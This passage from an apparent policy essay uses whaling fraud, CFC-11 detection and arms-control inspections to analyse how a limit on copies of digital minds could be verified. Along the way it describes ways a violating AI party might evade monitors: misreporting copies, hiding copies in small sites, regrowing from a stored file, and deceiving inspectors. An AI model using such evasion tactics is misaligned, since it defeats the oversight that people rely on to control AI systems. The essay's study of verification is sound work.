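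Some cheating continued. *What's the catch?* notes that one observer couldn't be on deck 24 hours a day. An observer on deck for 16 hours would see about two thirds of the whales if they arrived at random, but the crew could choose when to bring in the illegal ones. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that the catcher boats radioed ahead so that the crew could distract the observer. Officers sometimes invited observers to a cabin for food and vodka during the half hour or so it took to butcher a whale. In the scheme's first year, Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales. One fleet also recorded three small minke whales as two larger ones, which kept the reported weight plausible. A party could similarly report several copies as one faster mind using the same compute.

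The choice of observers made this easier. Observers on Soviet fleets came from the Japanese whaling industry while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, and Soviet observers sailed on Japanese ships. Japan had also been falsifying its records. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's reports from the Southern Hemisphere with the true records of one Soviet fleet. Before 1972, the Soviet fleet killed 5,536 female sperm whales, of which only 153 met the minimum legal length. Japan reported that 5,686 of its 5,799 met it, most by less than half a metre.

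If two parties both exceed a copying limit, exchanging inspectors would probably work no better. Rivals would make better inspectors, particularly if they did not know in advance which data centre they would visit.

### How the truth came out

In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed the illegal whaling at a conference on marine mammals. According to the foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, the audience was 1,500 scientists. The disclosure came 45 years after the illegal hunting began, too late to deter the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

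Correcting the record depended on people who had disobeyed orders. The rules required scientists to destroy the whale passports after a few months, usually by burning them. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who had also served as an inspector, thought it wrong to waste the data and secretly kept more than 57,000 passports, covering fifteen years of one fleet's whaling. According to NOAA Fisheries, the American biologist Robert Brownell recruited former Soviet colleagues to assemble the true figures, and Ivashchenko later corrected the North Pacific figures.

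Whistleblowers might be rarer among digital minds. If a clan's copies share the same aims and the clan deletes each one after its shift, a dissenter is unlikely to emerge or to keep a secret archive. But a dissenting copy that got a message out could send the whole record at once. A treaty could encourage this by offering informers safe hardware to run on.

### What a satellite can and can't show

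Governments and researchers can now look for ships without putting anyone on board. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with the positions that ships broadcast publicly, using neural networks to find vessels and tell fishing boats from other ships. About 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of transport and energy vessels.

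This doesn't mean that three quarters of industrial fishing is illegal. Many boats have no duty to broadcast, and some report privately to their own government. An image shows where a vessel was at a given moment, but not what the crew caught or whether they had a licence. The label "fishing vessel" is also an estimate.

Soviet whaling shows that spotting a fleet may not reveal whether its catch is legal. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes a Soviet fleet that spent two weeks hunting across the north-western Indian Ocean, where almost all of its catch was illegal. Modern satellites could have spotted the ships. But other countries already knew that Soviet fleets reached the Antarctic early and left it late, and the Soviets said the fleets had stopped in the tropics to train their harpooners. Someone would have had to examine the whales to establish that the catch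 was illegal.

In the same way, a satellite might find a large undeclared building with the cooling equipment of a data centre, which would give inspectors a reason to visit. Satellite images could not show whether the chips inside ran copies of a mind or weather forecasts, and they would not help inspectors find extra copies in a data centre that the party had already declared.

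## The ozone treaty and the illegal CFC-11 found in the air

Some factories release a gas that anyone downwind can measure, whereas a satellite can't show what the machines in a building are doing. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the world agreed to stop producing a gas called CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018, scientists used air samples to show that somebody was probably still making it.

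CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a group of chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone. More of the sun's ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops. Every UN member state has joined the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the parties have phased out 99.5% of the substances that deplete ozone.

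### Why countries joined

In the 1980s a small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments had few factories to control, and the big producers were developing substitutes to sell once CFCs were gone. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country made them. A party that limited its own copying while everyone else kept copying would have no such gain, and would probably become weaker relative to the others.

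The protocol also banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers or customers. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) explains that each country would otherwise do best by leaving the cuts to others, but trade restrictions make it prefer to join once enough others have. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no member had to stop trading with outsiders before the group was big enough for the ban to hurt those outsiders.

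Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. In November 2026 the parties agreed to give the fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. Barrett argues that such payments mostly shift the free-rider problem to the rich countries, which then have to keep one another paying. He finds that payments alone hardly change how much cooperation a treaty can sustain when it has to enforce itself. The fur seal treaty also used payments, but it had only four members to hold together.

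### Emissions that should have been falling

Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008 and leaked a little of it every year. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2006, so the leaks should have shrunk as the stock ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of the gas at remote measuring stations fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had instead risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

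New production could have slowed the decline, and so could a change in how air circulates in the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn samples with more CFC-11 than usual had also started to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Simulations suggested that changes in circulation might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions.

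Faster leaks from old foam were also an unlikely cause, because the share of the stock escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues expected demolished buildings to release more of the gas first in rich countries, which had used most of it in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Unreported production was the best remaining explanation.

Hawaii is too far from Asia to show which country was responsible. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan and models of how the wind had carried the gas there. They estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for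 at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because much of the world has no station nearby.

The air samples could not show which industry was using CFC-11, but the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using it. They had found buyers of the gas, and the measurements then showed that the problem was much bigger than a few workshops.

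### Six years from violation to correction

China stepped up its inspections in 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, which was close to the level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, although that share is very uncertain.

| Event | Year | Years since emissions began to rise |
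|---|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | 2013 | 0 |
| Montzka presents the slower decline at scientific conferences | 2016 | 3 |
| The journal *Nature* publishes the global evidence | 2018 | 5 |
| *Nature* publishes the link to eastern China | 2019 | 6 |
| Emissions return to their earlier level | 2019 | 6 |
| *Nature* publishes confirmation of the fall | 2021 | 8 |

Foam traps much of the gas for decades, so the illegal production may have begun before 2013. By 2020 the unreported production had probably added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock in foam and equipment, which will keep leaking even though the plants have closed. But the correction seems to have lasted, as *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) reported a continuing fall in emissions of CFC-12, a related gas that the illegal plants may also have released.

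A six-year delay was tolerable because an illegal CFC plant doesn't build more CFC plants, but hidden copies can pay for more copies. In the earlier model, the violator that started with 1% of the enforcers' compute would have broken out before the first *Nature* paper appeared, even if its compute grew no faster than the world's stock did in 2025.

The Chinese government also seems to have been willing to stop the violations once it knew about them. The other parties did not cut off trade with China, and they probably didn't need to, because the violators were apparently companies evading their own government. In Soviet whaling, by contrast, the government itself falsified the records. Like China, a clan whose members made extra copies against its leaders' wishes might welcome outside evidence. If the leaders had ordered the copying, they would be more likely to dispute the evidence or hide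 the copies better.

### Why air sampling worked

CFC-11 has no natural source, so any unexplained rise must come from human activity. Winds spread it around the world, so other countries can measure it without permission to enter the violator's territory. Nobody can recover the gas once it is released. Montzka told the Associated Press (2018) that nature removes about 2% of it each year and that it stays in the air for about 50 years. A factory owner who shredded every invoice would therefore still leave evidence in the atmosphere, whereas Soviet whalers could burn the record of a whale.

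The method measures only what escapes, which may be only a fraction of what a factory produces. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that uncertainties are still too large to tell whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions have stopped, and that several other CFCs also have unexplained sources. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new measuring stations, particularly in the Global South, but couldn't agree on issues such as the terms for host countries.

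Some emissions are legal because the treaty lets factories make unlimited amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, as long as their governments report it (Reimann, Western and Lickley, 2026, *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*). Negotiators had assumed that very little would leak. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* summarizes the new estimate that about 3.6% escapes instead of 0.5%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. If a copying limit exempted brief copies, or copies made for research, more of those copies might likewise escape control than its drafters expected.

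Finding a discrepancy doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. In NOAA's 2022 assessment, emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that the protocol also controls, were up to eight times higher than expected. The gap still existed in November 2026. The parties responded by encouraging one another to share measurements voluntarily and asking scientists for more analysis.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

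Carbon dioxide is harder to trace than CFC-11 because it comes from forests, soils and oceans as well as nearly every industry. But governments can estimate fossil fuel emissions fairly well by counting the fuel, so free riding has been a bigger problem for climate treaties than poor detection. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) showed how severe free riding can be when no outside authority enforces the treaty.

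A guide from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example of his model. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each one's net benefit is

10Q − q²/8,

where q is the amount of pollution that it cuts and Q is the total that all ten cut. Everyone benefits equally from every cut, but each country pays for its own, and the cost rises steeply. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, since beyond that point another unit costs it more than the 10 it gets back. Members of a treaty also count the benefit to one another, so with two members each cuts 80 units, with three each cuts 120, and so on.

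| Treaty members | Net benefit per member | Net benefit per outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If two countries have a treaty, a third loses nothing by joining, because its net benefit is 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but gets 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves only about 12% of the possible gain. If all ten countries joined, any one of them could raise its net benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

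With other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include any number of countries, from none to all. But many countries join only when full cooperation would hardly improve on what they would do anyway. When cooperation could achieve a great deal, a self-enforcing treaty tends to have few members or require little of them.

This seems to contradict the earlier repeated-game model, in which 1,000 parties could keep an agreement as easily as two. That model relied on a threat to abandon the agreement after any violation. If the ten countries made that threat and one left anyway, the other nine would each get 16,600 if they continued without it but 3,800 if they carried out the threat, so they would be strongly tempted to back down. Barrett also analysed a repeated game, but allowed only punishments that the group would not prefer to call off, and again found that treaties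 could do little when many countries share the resource.

Parties to a copying limit would face the same temptation to forgive, and they would also have to worry that an outsider was growing. But the treaty might not need many members. If three parties owned nearly all the chips, a treaty among them would cover nearly all the copying, at least until someone else built more chips.

### Kyoto and Paris

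The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries only. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period, 2008–2012, met their targets, nine of them with the help of emission credits. But some targets required no effort, because emissions had collapsed along with eastern European industry after 1990. Barrett called Kyoto's limits too generous in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

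Under Kyoto, the penalty for missing a target was having to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. A country could escape the penalty by leaving the treaty or refusing a target for the next period. Japan and Russia refused further targets, although not because they had missed their first ones. The second period ended in 2020, and there was no third. Barrett had warned in his 2000 article that the negotiators were preoccupied with targets and timetables when they should have worked out how to enforce them and get countries to take part.

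Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone. Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their new targets by the deadline in February 2025. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but the UN Environment Programme estimated later that year that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if countries carried out all their pledges. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. Leaving required only a year's notice each time.

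Limits on greenhouse gases can work. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. Substitutes for HFCs were available, and the treaty already had its fund and trade restrictions. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more. Extra copies of a digital worker might be even harder to replace, because a copy costs almost nothing to train and the most productive substitute for it may be another copy.

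### Penalties for outsiders and deposits from members

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed discouraging free riding on climate policy through a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, a small tariff was enough to sustain a large club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but keeping members was much harder at $100, so deeper commitments need harsher penalties. In a 2008 article, Barrett doubted that countries would impose very strong trade restrictions, because the restrictions would also hurt the countries imposing them, and other countries might not accept them as legitimate.

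The European Union's carbon border charge resembles Nordhaus's tariff but is much narrower. It has applied since January 2026 to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must cover the emissions from making these goods with certificates, which go on sale in February 2027 at a price tied to the EU's own carbon market. The charge starts small and rises until 2034, as the EU withdraws free permits from its own factories. Importers pay less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, which gives other governments a reason to introduce one and keep the revenue. But the charge puts no pressure on countries that export none of these goods to the EU.

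*A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Jon Hovi and others, 2012) proposes that each country pay a large deposit when it ratifies a climate treaty and add to it each year until the commitment period begins. The country would get its deposit back if it met its target and lose some or all of it if it didn't. This is a version of the escrow that Assadi suggests.

Deposits can keep members honest, but the worked model shows that they also make joining less attractive. A party with δ = 0.5 obeyed the limit only if the others were certain to detect a violation. Suppose it has paid a deposit of 12, which it gets back in the next period unless they catch it cheating. That refund is worth 6 to it today, so it now risks losing 8 by cheating instead of 2, and a detection probability of 1/4 deters it. But it would lose 6 by paying 12 for a refund it values at 6, and the limit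 is worth only 4 to it (2 now and 2 for all later periods), so it would rather stay out. A treaty that uses deposits may therefore also need penalties for outsiders.

### What AI agents could trade, deposit or leave behind

AI agents could refuse to sell chips, spare parts, electricity or software to outsiders, or to buy their work. Withholding new chips would probably work best, as long as few parties can make them. Old chips fail and become outdated, so a party cut off from new ones would grow more slowly each year. But a violator with a large stock of idle chips could fill them with copies in days, long before the embargo hurt it. An embargo would also have little effect on a party that could make its own hardware.

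Idle chips might therefore make the best deposit. If each party stored its spare chips in its rivals' data centres, it would have something to lose and would be unable to fill those chips with copies overnight. The parties would need to replace the chips as they became outdated, or the deposits would lose value. Each holder would be tempted to make a false accusation and keep the chips it held, so it would be safer to divide each deposit among several rivals and let them keep it only if most of them agreed. Even then, a party close to breakout might abandon its deposit or expect to take it back by force.

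Running copies leave traces that are easier to hide than CFC-11. The copies use power and give off heat, but so does a weather forecast on the same chips, and the heat soon disperses. Once a copy stops, there may be nothing left to measure, so inspectors would have to detect it while it was running. By contrast, Montzka and colleagues could detect gas from plants that might already have closed.

The copies' work could leave a more lasting trace. If a violator sold the labour of a million hidden copies working as contract lawyers, the price of legal work would fall everywhere, and any party could see the drop without visiting the violator. But better software would also lower the price, and a violator whose copies designed weapons or faster chips for its own use would sell nothing, so their work would not show up in prices this way.

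Another clue was carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11. Emissions of it from eastern China also rose after 2013, then fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. Running extra copies also requires supplies, in this case chips, so unexplained chip purchases could give the other parties an early warning. However, they would show only that a party could exceed the limit, not that it was doing so.

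## Arms limits with and without inspection

Equipment for making biological weapons is as ambiguous as a stock of chips, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for well over a decade. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, which are large and easy to recognize, and let each side inspect the other.

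### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Members may keep the amounts they need for peaceful purposes. Negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union opposed them and Western governments thought germs had little military value. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any investigation there.

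The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the laboratory but had no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate in the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

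Other governments learned about the wider programme mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied having a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, left for the United States that year and described the programme in detail. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having biological weapons, which Russia denies.

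Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove it. A party that kept to a copying limit could have the same trouble reassuring its rivals, who might then break it.

### Regrowth from a small hidden stock

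Destroying most of a stock of bacteria achieves very little. If a culture doubles every hour, a party that destroys 99.9% of it can regrow it in about ten hours, since ten doublings multiply what is left by 1,024. Replacing a missile, by contrast, takes a factory, materials and usually months of work.

Like bacteria, copies of a digital mind can multiply again from a single one. Suppose inspectors watch a party delete all but one of a million copies. If the party has enough idle chips and doubles its copies daily, it will have a million again in twenty days. It could also start from a stored file, kept on a drive small enough to carry in a bag. Inspectors therefore have little hope of confirming that a party has destroyed every copy.

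Bacteria for weapons have to be grown in tanks, much as copies of a digital mind need chips to run. Soviet planners kept seed cultures and built factories that could start production when war threatened. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made around 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. Inspectors looking for a threat on that scale should look for the factory rather than the seed cultures, because they have some chance of finding it. Similarly, the parties to a copying treaty could mostly ignore stored files if they kept good track of large computing sites.

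### Thirty years of talks about inspections

Governments began to seriously consider inspections for the biological convention after the Soviet programme came to light. The BWC Special Conference (1994) recalled that experts had studied how checks might affect research and industry, and noted that technical questions remained, such as which germs to cover and in what quantities. A group open to all members then started to negotiate a protocol. Under a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), each member would have declared its activities to a new organization, perhaps within 60 days of the protocol taking effect. The negotiators had not yet agreed on the number of days or on whether to use the word "verification".

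In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said further changes would not save it. American officials argued that inspections would be unlikely to catch a cheat, because a small weapons programme can look just like legal research. They also thought inspections would expose drug companies' trade secrets and American defences against germ attacks. That December the United States asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate, and their conference broke up without agreement.

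American officials had some evidence that inspectors could miss a small programme. A team working for the Defense Department had recently built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, and the purchases attracted no attention. The team grew only harmless relatives of anthrax. But the project also illustrates the worry about exposure, since the US government kept it secret until journalists reported it in September 2001.

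The members took up verification again in 2022. CBW Events, which reports on these meetings, counted 184 members that year and described a deep split between those who wanted negotiations and those who resisted them. The two sides compromised on a working group to consider seven topics, including compliance and verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that this decision doesn't affect the mandate of the group that stopped negotiating in 2001.

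Progress has been slow because the working group decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), members had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by late August, at least informally. They still disagreed about whether any verification measures could be legally binding. Even if adopted, the report would only set up another group to discuss verification. A United Nations transcript of the August session shows that the topics proposed for that group include "agents and toxins, including quantities", a question the 1994 conference had already listed as unresolved.

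The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged members to agree on the recommendations that week so that a conference in 2027 could adopt them. As of the end of 2026, the convention has no inspectors, more than fifty years after it was signed.

CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared, and largely credits the convention. The ban may well have helped by making these weapons disreputable. But most governments also had little use for them, whereas nearly every party would have a use for extra copies. Parties would therefore be much more tempted to break a copying limit that relied only on disapproval.

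### How inspectors counted missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check the numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

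Satellites alone could not have enforced this ban, because the missiles' launchers could move at night. So each side was allowed to inspect the other's bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a legal long-range missile that resembled a banned one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a sensor at the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the legal ones.

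The treaty also made satellites more useful. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for legal mobile missiles and bring the missiles outside. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply, which left little time to move anything.

New START, which took effect in 2011, capped long-range weapons without banning them. According to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. The table compares New START with the INF Treaty.

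| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 2011–2026 |
| Permitted number | None | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total |
| Short-notice visits | 20 a year, later 15 and then 10, ending in 2001 | Up to 18 a year |
| Checks at Votkinsk | Resident inspectors until 2001 | 48 hours' notice before a missile left |

Each missile and heavy bomber under New START had a unique identifier, like a serial number. Each side told the other where every missile was and when it moved. If inspectors found a missile with an unlisted number, or a listed missile in the wrong place, they had evidence of a violation without counting the whole arsenal. A cheat therefore had to keep every illegal missile hidden permanently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that advance notice from the Votkinsk missile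 factory gave the United States time to watch by satellite as a new missile left.

The State Department divides the 18 annual visits into ten to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads, though the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Even a few visits can deter cheating if the host can't predict them. Suppose a country has understated the warheads on 5% of its missiles. If inspectors check one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they have a 40% chance of finding a false declaration within a year and a 92% chance within five years.

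buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the total at more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over ten years. Parties to a copying limit could declare their data centres, number their chips and accept random visits in the same way. But New START's inspectors had only 800 launchers and bombers on each side to keep track of, while Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million leading AI chips in one quarter of 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of 2 million chips, a party could use the missing ones to run about 800 copies at two dozen chips each.

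New START also limited spare equipment. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the ceiling of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping many unused launchers, which would have let it expand quickly after leaving the treaty. A copying limit could cap idle chips for the same reason.

### How the nuclear limits ended

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. American officials say that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile around 2008. In their account, Russia fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, which Russia denied. RUSI's *New START Expiry* records that the United States left the treaty in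 2019, citing Russian violations. The old inspections might not have caught this missile, because it came from a different factory.

Russia broke the inspection rules of New START more openly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, the United States declared it in violation in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russian participation the next month. The United States knew of the violation at once because its inspectors could not get in. It responded by withholding its data, missile notifications and test measurements, and by suspending inspections of its own forces, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. This deprived Russia of some information but left both countries less able to detect further cheating. If a party to a copying limit refuses inspections, the others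 would do better to withhold chips or trade and keep monitoring.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the single five-year extension it allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left American and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump wanted a new treaty and called the old one badly negotiated. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounted that Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place temporarily, but the United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China.

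*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions no new limits. Inspection had made the treaties workable while both governments wanted them, but it could not keep either government in them.

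### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman ask why most countries build weapons without any agreed limit, when two rivals could limit their weapons, keep the same balance of power and save money. Rivals worried about cheating could let inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who can prove compliance may also learn things that would help their own side attack.

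In their model, one country may secretly try to build new weapons while another monitors it. The two can make a deal only if both of these conditions hold:

1. **Transparency.** Monitoring must be good enough to deter the country that might build weapons.
2. **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other country would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

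The transparency condition resembles the one in the earlier repeated-game model, but it adds the chance that cheating succeeds before anyone notices. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total that the two countries save by having a deal, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. If the effort itself costs almost nothing, as copying might, their condition for deterring a secret violation simplifies to

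τ ≥ λ(G − S) / ((1 − λ)S).

Suppose S = 2 and G = 5. If cheating has a 20% chance of success per period, monitoring has to detect at least 37.5% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success is 40%, it has to detect all of them. A party with idle chips could copy quickly, so its rivals would probably demand very close monitoring. But the security condition limits how much the monitoring can detect. If deterrence requires 90% detection, but inspections that detect more than 70% would make an attack worthwhile, the parties can't make a deal.

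Coe and Vaynman find that without the security problem, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the country being monitored could open up until the other was satisfied. They also note that a ban usually needs closer monitoring than a generous cap. A hidden warhead matters far more if the agreed number is zero than if it is a hundred, so a copying treaty would be easier to monitor if it allowed each party a large population.

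### The evidence from Iraq and two arms races

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. It mostly obstructed them at places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the offices of his security service. That service had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him from assassination. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

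Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war. That seems too confident, because the American government also had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. But the case is good evidence that an innocent party may refuse inspection and others may punish it for refusing.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without using inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it. The same countries failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories could switch to making warplanes and conscripts could quickly become soldiers. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain feared they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described its forces' lack of supplies.

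Cold War talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites had improved enough for the superpowers to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed INF inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed only after narrowing the inspections, even though the Soviet Union could then hide some violations.

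Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The rivals had other reasons to build weapons, so not all of that spending can be attributed to fear of inspection. Domestic political change can also make a deal possible, according to a summary of Vaynman's later book in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). That fits the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union accepted after Gorbachev came to power. Clans of copies that never change their leaders or aims may offer fewer such opportunities.

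### What an inspector could take from a digital mind

Like battleships, the largest data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. They use a great deal of power and satellites can spot them, so parties to a copying limit could probably cap them without letting inspectors inside. But after the naval treaties limited battleships, governments kept spending on weapons the treaties did not cover. Parties to a copying limit might likewise move their extra copies into many small sites.

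Checking what runs inside a site is much riskier. Unlike an inspector counting missiles, an inspector with full access to a digital mind's stored state could steal it by copying it. The inspecting side would then have a worker or strategist that its rival had spent years developing. It could also test thousands of arguments and tricks on the stolen mind to learn how to deceive the original. Running these copies might also break the limit that the inspection was meant to enforce.

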